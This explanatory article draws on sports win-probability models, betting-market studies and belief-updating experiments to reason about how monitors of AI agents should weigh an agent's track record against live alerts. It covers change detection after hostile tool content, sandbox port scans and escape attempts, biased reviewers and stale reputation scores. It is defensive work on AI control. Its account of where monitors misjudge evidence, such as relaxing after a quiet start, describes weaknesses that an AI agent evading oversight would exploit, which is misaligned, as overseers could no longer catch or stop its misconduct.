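A half-time tie between equal teams implies even odds, so multiplying the pre-game odds by them changes nothing. But a 90% favourite should usually be ahead by then, and it has only half a game left to use its advantage. The Stern–Winston formula allows for this by shrinking the pre-game point spread as time runs out. KenPom also thought a 70% forecast was too low, and gave the pre-game estimate a weight equal to the square root of the share of time left, which is 71% at half-time.

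For a monitor, the difference can be much larger. Suppose that 2% of all runs go bad, and that a live model that doesn't use the agent's record gives the current run a 20% chance of going bad. The evidence from the run has multiplied the odds by about 12. If the agent's own prior is 10%, the correct probability is 58%, but an equal-weight average gives 15%. If the agent's prior is 0.1%, the correct probability is 1.2%, but the average gives 10%. Averaging therefore underestimates the risk for the agent with a bad record and overestimates it for the one with a good record.

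Multiplication works only if the live estimate leaves out the track record, and an estimate from past games may include it. KenPom's *The 18th-most improbable win* counts 2,586 college games from the 2011–12 season in which a team led by at least ten points with five minutes left. The trailing team had been the pre-game favourite in 56 of these games and came back to win four of them (7%). In the rest, the trailing team came back to win only five (0.2%). Leading teams are mostly the better teams, so their win rate already reflects team strength, and multiplying it by the pre-game odds would count strength twice. KenPom avoided this by building its table from about 700 games between nearly equal teams. A monitor's designers could do something similar by measuring likelihood ratios among agents with similar records.

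### What the pre-game forecast was worth

In the two NBA seasons that Maddox and colleagues used for scoring, the pre-game forecast alone had a Brier score of 0.2167, the live estimate alone had 0.1697, and the two combined had 0.1598. ESPN's model, whose workings are not public, scored 0.1582. The table shows how the benefit of combining the forecast and the live estimate changed during a game in the 2018–19 season.

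| Minutes left | Live estimate only | With the pre-game forecast | ESPN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 0.1761 | 0.1702 | 0.1666 |
| 12 | 0.1194 | 0.1168 | 0.1181 |
| 6 | 0.0935 | 0.0927 | 0.0931 |
| 3 | 0.0775 | 0.0773 | 0.0769 |
| 1 | 0.0537 | 0.0537 | 0.0536 |

The pre-game forecast clearly helped at half-time but made no difference with a minute left, and the same was true the next season. ESPN's advantage at half-time may come from a better pre-game forecast, but nobody outside ESPN can check this without access to its model.

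Including the forecast mattered more than the exact rule for its weight. The time-only rule improved the in-game score from 0.1697 to 0.1622, about three-quarters of the total improvement. A better source of pre-game forecasts also helped a little. When Maddox and colleagues replaced TeamRankings with Elo ratings, which go up after wins and down after losses by amounts that depend on the opponent, the pre-game score worsened from 0.2167 to 0.2179 and the in-game score from 0.1598 to 0.1605.

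The pre-game forecast helped more in college basketball. *Bayesian estimation of in-game home team win probability for college basketball* (2022), by the same authors, used the time-only rule, and the forecast improved the Brier score from 0.1450 to 0.1284 in one season and from 0.1396 to 0.1261 in the next. This is probably because college teams differ more in strength; one game in the data ended 116–12. By the same logic, trust scores should help little when an operator's agents all run on the same model, but could help a lot in a marketplace with agents from hundreds of developers.

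### Soccer and the shortage of goals

Basketball teams score dozens of times in a game, while a soccer match has about three goals. In *Who Will Win It?* (Robberechts, Van Haaren and Davis, 2019), models common in American sports did poorly on soccer. Two kinds of logistic regression and a random forest, which predicted a win, draw or loss directly, gave poorly calibrated forecasts of draws. Almost 30% of the matches ended in a draw, and when the margin is one goal or less, another goal can change the result.

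Robberechts and colleagues instead predicted how many more goals each team would score. They divided a match into 100 parts and estimated each team's chance of scoring in each remaining part from the difference in Elo ratings and from events such as goals, red cards and attacking passes. Adding the predicted goals to the current score gives the chances of a win, draw and loss. Only this one of the four models was well calibrated on the 2,227 test matches.

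Team strength thus affects the forecast through the expected rate of future goals. Suppose the stronger team scores 1.8 goals per match on average and the weaker team 0.9, at steady and independent rates. The table shows their chances while the score stays 0–0.

| Minutes left, score 0–0 | Stronger team wins | Draw | Weaker team wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 59% | 23% | 18% |
| 45 | 45% | 38% | 18% |
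| 15 | 23% | 67% | 11% |

The longer a match stays at 0–0, the less likely the stronger team is to win, because it has less time left to score. It is still twice as likely as the other team to score the next goal. This is consistent with the model of Robberechts and colleagues, in which the average effect of the Elo difference on the scoring rate changed little during a match, although the estimate became less certain.

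A goalless first half is weak evidence about how good the teams are, and a model can easily read too much into it. Clegg, Song and Cartlidge (2026), in *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting*, tested several models on 280 Premier League matches. One of them, by Zou and colleagues, revises each team's scoring rate during the match:

revised rate = pre-match rate × (r + goals scored) / (r + goals expected so far)

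This is the same formula as for imaginary runs, with goals in place of failures. Zou and colleagues set r to the number of goals the team is expected to score in 45 minutes, so the prior has only as much weight as half a match of play. If the score is still 0–0, the model has cut both teams' scoring rates by 30% after 20 minutes and by 50% at half-time. It therefore gives a draw far too high a probability.

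Clegg and colleagues gave the model by Zou and colleagues scoring rates derived from the prices on Betfair, a betting exchange, just before kick-off. They gave the same rates to a much simpler model, which never revises them and only reduces the expected goals as time passes. They compared forecasts by the ranked probability score, a version of the Brier score for ordered outcomes, where lower is again better. The simple model scored 0.1332 and the Zou model 0.1395. The best model they tried, which also used red cards and shots, scored 0.1325. Betfair's prices during the match scored 0.1281, so bettors evidently use information that all these models lack.

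The source of the pre-match rates mattered more than the extra live data. In the best model, using market prices instead of past results improved the score by 0.0033, while counting shots improved it by 0.0007. Robberechts and colleagues saw a similar effect in 48 matches of the 2018 World Cup. The website FiveThirtyEight had better pre-match ratings, and its forecasts were more accurate early in the matches but not near the end.

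In *In-play forecasting in football using event and positional data*, Klemp and colleagues (2021) tested whether the first half reveals anything new about the teams. They forecast only the second-half result, because a 3–0 lead at half-time makes a win likely even if it doesn't help predict how the teams will play after the break. According to Clegg and colleagues, first-half goals added no significant information once the model included the pre-match odds.

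Many agent runs resemble a goalless match, with hundreds of routine steps and perhaps one that matters. Suppose an agent breaks a rule once in 1,000 risky steps on average, and the first 200 of a run's 400 risky steps pass without a violation. If the prior counts as much as 10,000 observed steps, the estimated rate hardly changes, and the chance of at least one violation in the remaining 200 steps is about 18%. If the prior counts as only 200 steps, the estimated rate halves and the chance falls to about 10%. A monitor using that weaker prior would relax its scrutiny after a quiet start, just as the model by Zou and colleagues predicts a draw after 20 goalless minutes.

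A single attempt to escape a sandbox is strong evidence that an agent is unreliable if reliable agents almost never try it. A soccer goal is poor evidence of a team's strength because weak teams also score often, so the comparison with soccer does not extend to violations.

### Why a thousand steps are not a thousand observations

All the seconds of a basketball game share one result, as do the plays of a football game, so a dataset holds less information than its size suggests. In the college basketball paper, each Brier score averages more than 26 million data points, which come from only 10,853 games. Maddox and colleagues suggest that differences of a few ten-thousandths between the scores may be real because each averages so many data points, but the shared results weaken that argument.

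Brill and colleagues used a simplified version of American football to measure how much accuracy a win-probability model loses because all plays in a game share one result. The ball moves one step left or right at random on each of 56 plays, so the true win probability is known exactly. They trained a decision-tree model on 4,101 complete games, about as many as in a real dataset of 16 NFL seasons. The model was only as accurate as one trained on 56% as many plays, each from a different game. With half as many games, the figure fell to 31%. Brill and colleagues expect the loss to be greater in real football, which has many more possible game states.

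Training on all the plays gave much better results than training on one random play from each game, because the extra plays cover more game states. Designers of agent monitors should likewise train on every step of a run, but should not treat the steps as independent when they judge how certain a result is.

Ignoring the dependence makes estimates look too precise. Brill and colleagues used the bootstrap, which refits the model to random resamples of the data, to compute intervals that should have contained the true win probability 90% of the time. When they resampled individual plays, the intervals contained it only 60% of the time. Resampling whole games raised this to 71%, and also resampling the plays within each game raised it to 76%. To reach 90%, the intervals had to be 6.3 percentage points wide on average.

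Resampling whole games is a sensible minimum when comparing two finished models. Clegg and colleagues did this with their 280 matches and 27,710 forecasts, and found that Betfair predicted the right result 1.0 percentage points more often than their best model (95% interval 0.3 to 1.8).

The formula for judges with correlated errors gives a rough idea of the problem for agents. If a monitor scores 50 steps per run and its errors within a run have an average correlation of 0.5, those 50 scores carry about as much information about its average error as two independent scores. A test with 1,000 runs then produces 50,000 scores but is only about as precise as one with 2,000 independent scores.

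## Betting markets and laboratory subjects: weak signals and strong signals

Win-probability models use a formula or thousands of past games to weight live evidence. A person watching a game or an AI agent usually has to judge by eye how much a new event matters. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2024) that people make too much of weak signals and too little of strong ones. Their evidence comes from card decks, basketball fans, a betting exchange and stock options.

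### Guessing the deck

In the main experiment, 500 people recruited online estimated the probability that a card came from each of two decks. One deck had more spades and the other had more diamonds, in mirror-image proportions. A computer chose a deck at random and showed the suit of one card from it. If 52% of the first deck's cards were spades, a spade meant a 52% chance that the card came from that deck. Augenblick and colleagues used 16 signal strengths, from cards that indicated the correct deck 50.5% of the time to cards that did so 95.3% of the time. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the exact answer hard to work out in one's head. More accurate answers gave a better chance of a $100 bonus.

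Augenblick and colleagues measured strength in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the signal's likelihood ratio. On this scale a useless signal has a strength of 0, and the strengths of independent signals add up. The answers fitted this rule:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

| Card is right | True strength | Perceived strength | Perceived / true | Resulting answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
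| 52% | 0.08 | 0.13 | 1.6 | 53% |
| 64% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.0 | 64% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 72% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.60 | 0.73 | 83% |

People over-reacted to signals that were right less than 64% of the time and under-reacted to stronger ones. Earlier researchers had mostly reported under-reaction, probably because they had not tested weak signals. A 2019 survey by the economist Daniel Benjamin covers 21 papers with experiments of this type, and none of the experiments showed people an individual card or chip that was right less than 60% of the time.

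Augenblick and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's uncertainty about how strong a signal is. A participant knows which deck a spade favours but has only a rough idea of how strongly. It is therefore sensible to move the estimate towards the strength that signals usually have, which raises low estimates and lowers high ones. In their model, the exponent of 0.76 is the weight on the person's own estimate, and the other 0.24 goes to the typical strength. This compromise is like the one between real and imaginary runs, but it estimates the strength of a signal instead of a failure rate.

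If people could estimate strength exactly, the exponent would be 1 and the bias would disappear. The bias was indeed larger among people whose answers varied more and among those who did worse on a short reasoning test, and it shrank with practice.

### Unequal priors and basketball fans

A second experiment, with another 500 people, also varied the prior, giving the first deck a 1 in 2, 1 in 3 or 1 in 4 chance of being the right one. The exponent fell to 0.61 and the switching point rose to 68%. People gave the prior nearly its full weight. When the fitted rule allowed for neglect of the prior, the weight on the prior's log-odds was 0.94, so people treated a 25% prior as about 26%. But the experiment made the prior easy to see, and no prior was close to 1 in 1,000.

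The third experiment replaced cards with basketball. Augenblick and colleagues gave 500 fans a game situation between two unnamed teams, with 2 minutes 40 seconds left in a quarter, and told them one team's chance of winning according to a public win-probability calculator. The fans then revised that chance after each of four possessions. A basket in the first quarter is weak evidence about who will win, and the fans gave it about 1.6 times its proper weight. They gave fourth-quarter baskets less than two-thirds of their proper weight.

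The exponent for the fans was only 0.41, and their fitted switching point was a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, compared with 1.8 in the first card experiment. The 64% figure is therefore specific to that card experiment. A lower switching point makes sense if people move their estimates towards the signal strength they are used to, since a single basket is rarely strong evidence about the result.

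People's reactions also depend on what they have to judge. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024) found that people under-reacted when they inferred a hidden state but over-reacted when they forecast an outcome from the same information. A human reviewer might likewise be slow to conclude that an agent has a bad trait, yet quick to predict that its next run will fail. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) proposes a related model, based on limited attention, that predicts over-reaction in complex environments.

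### Testing forecasts without knowing the right answer

In a real market, nobody knows the correct probability at each moment. Augenblick and colleagues therefore used a test from Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, which needs only the forecasts themselves. It compares two quantities:

- Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast.
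- Uncertainty is p × (1 − p), where p is the forecast. It is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

For a rational forecaster, the average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty. Suppose someone forecasts whether two coin tosses will both come up heads. The forecast starts at 25%, where uncertainty is 0.1875. Half of the time the first toss is tails and the forecast drops to 0%, a movement of 0.0625. Otherwise it rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, a movement of 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. The average movement is 0.1875, the same as the uncertainty at the start.

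The proof takes one line of algebra. If a forecast moves from p to q, then

movement − fall in uncertainty = (2p − 1) × (p − q)

A rational forecast equals its own next value on average, like the price of the fair football ticket, so the right-hand side averages zero. If a forecaster over-reacts, high forecasts tend to fall back and low ones to rise, so movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty. Under-reaction has the opposite effect.

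Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events, and found that their forecasts moved 20% too much. The live win probabilities of the baseball website FanGraphs moved about 7% too little. A forecaster who responds correctly to the latest signal but forgets all earlier ones can be perfectly calibrated and still fail the test, because their forecasts will move far too much.

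### Betfair and the stock market

Augenblick and colleagues ran the test on more than 5 million prices from Betfair, covering about 260,000 games in five sports. They also used options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A suitable combination of options pays $1 if the index ends within a certain range, so its price implies a probability for that range. The options data cover 955 expiry dates between 1996 and 2018.

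Signals usually get stronger as a game nears its end or an option nears expiry, because less can happen afterwards to reverse them. If markets misjudge strength as the card players did, prices should move too much early on and too little near the end. Prices followed this pattern in all five sports and in the options. Basketball prices switched from moving too much to moving too little around the end of the third quarter, close to where the fans had switched. Option prices switched about ten days before expiry.

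For each market, Augenblick and colleagues divided the time into 24 equal stretches and fitted a line relating average movement to the average fall in uncertainty. A rational market would have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. All the intercepts were above zero. The slopes for the five sports ranged from 0.81 in basketball to 0.95 in ice hockey, and the slope for the options was 0.68. The average intercept in sport was about 0.0018, which is the movement a price would produce if it rose by 3 percentage points and fell back in every stretch without any news.

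This would barely show up in a test on whole games, because the early and late errors nearly cancel. After removing very small trades, Augenblick and Rabin found only about 1% too much movement on Betfair.

Two objections apply to the market results but not to the card experiments. The first is that a price combines many traders' beliefs with their attitudes to risk and their speculation about what other traders will do. Investors may pay extra for an option that pays out in a crash, which makes a crash look more likely than they think it is. Adjusting for this raised the slope for options only from 0.68 to 0.73. Augenblick and colleagues also compare early and late prices within the same market, so a constant distortion would matter less than one that changes towards the end. The second objection is that random noise in prices could cause some of the early movement. But noise always adds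 movement, so it can't explain why prices later move too little.

The other objection is that closeness to the end is only a proxy for signal strength. Traders might misjudge how much the remaining time matters, even if they could judge signal strength correctly in other settings. The basketball experiment has the same weakness, since differences in signal strength there came almost entirely from the time left in the game. The evidence that signal strength is the cause therefore comes mainly from the card experiments, where Augenblick and colleagues varied it directly. A similar pattern appears in the markets, where real money is at stake.

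### Many faint oddities and one plain violation

These results suggest how a monitor could go wrong if it estimates a signal's strength without calculating it. But the results come from people and markets, and a language model that judges agents may make different errors.

Suppose 1% of runs are bad. In one run the agent does 20 slightly odd things, each independent of the others and with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. In another run the only odd thing it does is scan the sandbox for open ports, which has a likelihood ratio of 20. The table applies the rule from the first card experiment to each signal.

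| | True combined ratio | Perceived ratio | Correct risk | Perceived risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 faint oddities | 6.7 | 19 | 6% | 16% |
| One port scan | 20 | 7.6 | 17% | 7% |

With an alarm threshold of 10%, the monitor would stop the wrong run. It overrates each faint oddity only slightly, but the errors are all in the same direction, so they add up.

The table probably overstates the problem for a reviewer who reads all 20 oddities in one report. A 2023 draft of the paper by Augenblick and colleagues reports that people reacted less to three cards together than to one card of the same total strength. Participants always saw the single cards first, so they may simply have reacted less as the experiment went on. The table better fits a monitor that revises its score after every step, as the basketball fans did after every possession.

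The rule also assumes that people know which conclusion a signal supports. A spade clearly favours one deck, but an agent's unusual choice of tool may not be a sign of misconduct. When it is unclear what a signal supports, the model of Augenblick and colleagues predicts that people will under-react, and they may ignore very faint signals altogether.

People also bought too much weak evidence and too little strong evidence. In another part of the experiment, participants could buy up to three cards before guessing. When a card was right 55% of the time, it cost more than it was worth, but most people bought at least one. When a card was right 73% of the time, all three were worth buying, but 81% of people bought fewer. Curiosity may explain some of the unnecessary purchases. Even so, an operator could make a similar mistake by adding many weak detectors to a monitor instead of one strong check.

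The safest remedy is to measure likelihood ratios on runs with known outcomes rather than guess them. Shrinking all the evidence by the same power, as Dixon does, would not correct this bias. A power of one half would reduce the perceived ratio of the oddities from 19 to 4.4, but it would also reduce the port scan's from 7.6 to 2.8, further below the correct value of 20. An operator could instead fit the two numbers in the rule to the monitor's judgements of labelled runs, then reverse the rule to recover the true strengths.

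### Running the movement test on a monitor's log

An operator can also run the movement test on a monitor's log if each score is a running probability of the same event, such as "this run will break a limit". The operator compares the sum of the squared changes in the score, p, with the total fall in p × (1 − p). The equality holds for any part of a run, so the operator does not need to know how a stopped run would have ended.

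If scores start at 1%, uncertainty starts at 0.0099, and average movement per run should not exceed that. A score that rises to 5% and returns to 1% adds 0.0032 to the movement. An average of three such swings per run would add 0.0096, which is close to the limit even if every run ended with the monitor certain of the outcome.

For scores near zero, the difference between movement and the fall in uncertainty is roughly q − p, the rise in the score, so the test mainly checks whether scores drift upwards on average. If they start at 1% and average 1.5% halfway through, the monitor may be over-reacting, but an overly favourable trust score would cause the same drift, and the test alone cannot distinguish between these causes.

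The test also needs a lot of data. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin require a total movement of at least 3. With a starting score of 1%, that takes about 300 runs if every outcome becomes certain, and more if many remain uncertain.

The operator has to test weak-signal and strong-signal steps separately to find out whether a monitor over-reacts to the first and under-reacts to the second. Otherwise the two errors may cancel, as they did on Betfair. The operator must group the steps by something known before the score changes, such as which detector is about to report. Grouping them by how far the score moved would bias the test, because the size of the move is part of what is being tested.

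## Detecting a change partway through: the regime-shift experiments

An agent that starts a run well can go wrong partway through. A tool may return a web page containing hostile instructions, which *Amplify, Don't Create* (2026) describes as a central risk for agents that use tools. Harmless material can affect an agent too. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-5's stated beliefs and behaviour shifted a lot after debates and attempts at persuasion, while Claude 4 Sonnet was more prone to gradual shifts as it read or did research. An agent's record from before the run is a poor guide to what it will do after such a change.

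Simply multiplying likelihood ratios doesn't allow for a change partway through, because it treats the agent as either sound or bad for the whole run. Suppose a new agent has a 2% prior probability of being bad, and a clean step is 1.5 times as likely from a sound agent as from a bad one. After 20 clean steps, the probability that the agent is bad has dropped to about 1 in 160,000. If the agent then scans the sandbox for open ports, which a bad agent is 20 times as likely to do as a sound one, the probability rises only to about 1 in 8,000.

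### Adding the chance of a change

The remedy is to add, before each step, the chance q that the agent has just gone bad. If the odds so far are o, then

odds before the new signal = (o + q) / (1 − q)

The monitor then multiplies by the signal's likelihood ratio as usual. If the agent is bad with probability p, allowing for a change raises this to p + (1 − p) × q and leaves a probability of (1 − p) × (1 − q) that it is sound. Dividing the first by the second gives the formula for the new odds. The calculation assumes that an agent that has gone bad stays bad for the rest of the run.

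The review *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) gives an equivalent update as part of mathematician Albert Shiryaev's test, which raises an alarm once the probability that a change has happened passes a threshold. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), if q is the same at every step, this test has the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm.

With this update, suspicion has a floor. Each clean step lowers the odds, but each new step also brings a new chance of a change, and the odds settle where the two effects cancel:

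floor on the odds = q / (r × (1 − q) − 1)

Here r is how many times more likely a sound agent is than a bad one to give a clean signal. With q = 1% and r = 1.5, the probability floor is about 2%, however long the clean stretch lasts. The table shows two agents with different records over time.

| Clean steps so far | Agent with a good record | Agent with a bad record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 20% |
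| 5 | 1.8% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The agent with the good record starts below the floor, so suspicion of it rises over its clean steps. After 20 clean steps, a port scan raises the probability for either agent to 38%.

The starting prior has almost no effect after ten steps in this example, but the track record can still matter because it informs q. If an agent has read a lot of hostile text in past runs without going wrong, its q should be low. An equally long record of runs without any such text is weak evidence about q.

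A q of 1% is high for a real agent, since 63% of 100-step runs would then include a change. If q is 1 in 10,000 and r is still 1.5, the floor is about 0.02%. A better detector also lowers the floor. If q is 1% and r is 9, it is 0.13%. But if q is 1% and r is below about 1.01, there is no floor, and suspicion rises towards certainty even if every step looks clean.

### Three experiments with red and blue balls

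In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) tested how well people judge whether such a change has happened. A computer drew ten balls one at a time, starting from a bin of mostly red balls. Before each draw, it switched with probability q to a bin of mostly blue balls, and it never switched back. The subjects saw q and the mix of balls in each bin on the screen throughout. For a monitor, a red ball corresponds to a clean step and a blue ball to an alert.

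The same balls can imply very different chances of a switch. Massey and Wu (2003), in *Understanding under- and over-reaction*, give the example of a red ball followed by two blue ones. The chance that the computer has switched is 10% if each bin has 60% of its main colour and q is 2%, but 97% if each bin has 90% of its main colour and q is 20%.

In the first experiment of the 2005 paper, 40 people estimated this chance after every ball, and more accurate estimates earned them more money. Massey and Wu combined three levels of noise (a blue ball had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, 3 or 9) with four levels of stability (q was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%). The table gives the median change in the estimates after a blue ball, in percentage points.

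| Setting | Correct change | Subjects' change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy and stable (ratio 1.5, q = 2%) | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| Precise and unstable (ratio 9, q = 20%) | 23.1 | 11.6 |

By this measure, people under-reacted in 11 of the 12 settings and fell short by the most points in the precise, unstable one. The finding is therefore about where people react too little or too much relative to other settings. These two medians are weak evidence for it, because subjects made a smaller share of the correct change in the noisy, stable setting (39%) than in the precise, unstable one (50%).

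A fitted model gives better support. It estimates which values of q and the likelihood ratio would explain each answer if the rest of the calculation were correct. Subjects behaved as if a q of 2% were 3.4% and a q of 20% were 10%, so they treated a tenfold difference in stability as about threefold.

Random errors could produce a similar pattern, since someone who should answer 97% has more room to err downwards than upwards. Massey and Wu ruled this out in a second experiment with 32 people. They chose the balls so that the correct final answer was close to 40%, 50% or 60% in every setting. For example, three red balls followed by three blue ones in a noisy, stable setting implied about the same chance of a switch as red, red, blue, red, blue, red in a precise, unstable one. People still gave higher estimates when the balls suggested a change and the setting did not, and 29 of the 32 showed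 this pattern in most comparisons.

In the third experiment, 50 people predicted the colour of the next ball and earned 9 cents for each correct answer. They should have predicted blue once a switch was more likely than not. When they first predicted blue, the true chance of a switch averaged only 11% in the noisiest, most stable setting and 90% in the most precise and unstable one.

The 90% somewhat exaggerates the under-reaction. In that setting, a single early blue ball can raise the chance from under 25% to over 75%, so even a perfect predictor would usually switch well above 50%. The 11% is clearer evidence of over-reaction, although some early blue predictions may have been guesses, since 40% of the balls in the red bin were blue.

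### Why people neglect the system

Massey and Wu call their explanation system neglect. People attend mainly to the signal, which is the sequence of colours, and too little to the system that produces it, which is the noise and the chance of a switch (q). The signal is more noticeable because it changes with every draw. People who react to a blue ball in much the same way whatever the system will react too little when it is strong evidence of a switch and too much when it is weak evidence. Neglect of noise resembles the over-reaction to weak signals that Augenblick and colleagues found with cards, but neglect of q arises only when a change is possible.

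Practice helps only a little. Li, Massey and Wu (2025), in *Learning to detect change*, had 240 students do 20 rounds each with the same noise and q, and told them after every round whether and when the switch had happened. The bias shrank modestly, and average performance did not improve, though students did improve in some settings with precise signals. A human reviewer of agent runs would usually get less feedback than these students, and would not be shown q.

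In *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* (eLife, 2026), Wang, Wu and Wu repeated the task with subjects in a brain scanner. The first of their three experiments had 30 subjects and nine settings, each pairing a q of 1%, 5% or 10% with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, 3 or 9. Their index of over-reaction is the change in a subject's estimate minus the change that Bayes' rule requires. It tended to be positive in the noisy, stable setting and negative in the precise, unstable one, as system neglect predicts.

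They also fitted two sensitivity parameters. One multiplies q, and the other is an exponent on the likelihood ratio. Both equal 1 for someone who reasons correctly.

| | True value | Fitted sensitivity | Value subjects acted on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a switch (q) | 1% | 3.69 | 3.7% |
| | 5% | 1.04 | 5.2% |
| | 10% | 0.65 | 6.5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.5 | 1.69 | 2.0 |
| | 3 | 0.77 | 2.3 |
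| | 9 | 0.57 | 3.5 |

Subjects who misjudged q badly were no more likely than others to misjudge the likelihood ratio. The scans fit this result, since sensitivity to q correlated with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, and sensitivity to the likelihood ratio correlated with activity in a network of frontal and parietal areas. With 30 subjects the evidence is modest, and the correlations for q were only just statistically significant. The behavioural result is more useful for monitoring, because it means a reviewer who allows properly for a noisy detector may still misjudge how often agents change.

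### How much one alert should count

How a reviewer should respond to an alert depends on the detector and the agent. Suppose an alert follows a long clean stretch. If the detector is noisy, flagging 60% of a bad agent's steps and 40% of a sound agent's, a bad agent's step is 1.5 times as likely to be flagged. With a precise detector that flags 90% and 10%, it is 9 times as likely. The last column of the table uses the distorted values that the eLife subjects acted on, to illustrate how a reviewer with the same bias would respond.

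| Chance of a change per step | Detector | Correct probability that the agent is bad | Biased reviewer's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Noisy | 4% | 14% |
| 1% | Precise | 9% | 16% |
| 10% | Noisy | 39% | 23% |
| 10% | Precise | 53% | 26% |

With a stopping threshold of 12.5%, the monitor should let the run continue in the first two cases and stop it in the other two, but the biased reviewer would stop it in all four. With a threshold of 30%, the reviewer would never stop the run after a single alert, even when the correct probability is 53%.

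A language model acting as the monitor may have different biases. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 choose repeatedly between two options whose chances of a reward sometimes changed without warning. After the better option changed, people stayed with the old one for about 3 choices on average. GPT-5.2 and Gemini stayed for 7 to 11, and DeepSeek for 20 to 27. But *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that all the models it tested over-reacted to new data.

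Neither study had models monitor another agent, so an operator can't assume that either bias would occur in monitoring. A program can avoid the problem by applying the update itself and using the language model only to produce the signals.

### What an operator can estimate from logs

The detector's false alarm rate per step is the easiest number to estimate, because most logged runs are sound, but a rate estimated on one model may not hold for another. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, calibrated a monitor on healthy runs of a Qwen 2.5 agent and applied it to a Llama 3.1 agent with matched tasks and tools. The monitor raised alarms in 75% of the healthy Llama runs and ranked failing runs above healthy ones barely more often than chance. After recalibration on the Llama agent, its AUROC was 0.885.

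An operator therefore needs new healthy runs after each change of model. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends estimating a score's normal behaviour and then monitoring the score for persistent departures from it. Estimating the behaviour of a single score is also more manageable than estimating the full distribution of the data. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) points out that classic methods often require the full pre-change distribution, which is impractical for free-form text.

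It is harder to estimate what share of a bad agent's steps the detector flags, because ordinary logs contain few confirmed examples. An operator can plant hostile text or faults in test runs, but natural failures may look different. Dubey's monitors caught many planted failures, such as agents stuck in loops, but only one of three fabrications that arose naturally.

The chance of a change, q, is the number of confirmed changes divided by the number of steps that sound agents took. If an operator finds five changes in 10,000 runs of 50 steps, q is about 1 in 100,000. If it finds none, a 95% upper limit on q is 3 divided by the number of steps, or 6 in a million. Both figures are too low if the operator has missed some changes. They also average over very different steps. If agents read outside text in 20,000 of the steps, and all five changes came directly after one of these, q is 1 in 4,000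 for those steps and far lower for the rest.

When q is small and uncertain, the operator can leave it out of the calculation until the end. A running score R, known as the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, starts at 0. At each step the monitor adds 1 to R and multiplies the result by the signal's likelihood ratio. The odds that the agent has gone bad are roughly q × R. If the signals are clean, each with a ratio of 1/1.5, R settles at 2. A port scan with a ratio of 20 then raises it to 60. That implies a probability of about 0.06% if q is 1 in 100,000, and 1.5% if q is 1 in 4,000, as in a run that reads outside text at every step.

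For deliberate attacks, q also depends on how many people are planting hostile text and how good they are at it. A new campaign won't show up in old logs, so an operator that learns of one should raise q before any of its own agents go wrong.

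## Reputation scores for AI agents: how they are built and how they go stale

To turn logs of an agent's past runs into a trust score, most published systems start by counting good and bad runs. They differ mainly in how quickly they reduce the weight of old runs and how much a bad run lowers the score.

### Counting good and bad runs

In 2002 Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed the beta reputation system, which computes a score from the number of good runs, r, and bad runs, s:

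score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The score is the share of good runs in the agent's record after adding two imaginary runs, one good and one bad. An agent with no record therefore scores 0.5. After 200 good runs and one bad run, it scores 0.99.

This starting point is very pessimistic for most AI agents. After 200 good runs and no bad ones, the score still implies a failure rate of 1 in 202, which may be far above the true rate. An operator that knows the base rate for similar agents should start from that rate instead.

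### Forgetting old runs

The beta reputation system can also multiply r and s by a forgetting factor before it adds each new run. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) used a factor of 0.9 for language models that negotiate with each other. Each new run reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, so the whole record never counts for more than 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 runs, and the score stays between 1/12 and 11/12.

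| After 200 good runs | No forgetting | Factor of 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 0.995 | 0.92 |
| Score after one bad run | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Bad runs in a row before the score falls below 0.5 | 201 | 7 |

With forgetting, the score changes much faster when an agent changes, but it can't show how reliable a good agent is. Its maximum of 0.92 implies one failure in 12 runs, whether the agent has had 200 clean runs or 20,000. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the score overstates the risk by a factor of about 80. Operators can still use such a score to rank agents, but a monitor should not use it as a prior.

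A factor of 0.999 would raise the limit to 1,000 runs, and a full record would then fall below 0.5 only after almost 700 bad runs in a row. Anyone who chooses a forgetting factor therefore implicitly assumes how often agents change, an assumption that is explicit in the regime-shift calculation as q.

Sarker and colleagues count each negotiation as one unit of evidence, however many good or bad acts it contains, so that acts in the same negotiation aren't treated as independent observations. Nine good acts and one bad act add 0.9 to r, the total of good evidence, and 0.1 to s, the total of bad evidence. They also apply the forgetting factor after negotiations that produce no evidence. Ten such negotiations in a row lower the score of an agent with a perfect record from 0.92 to 0.82.

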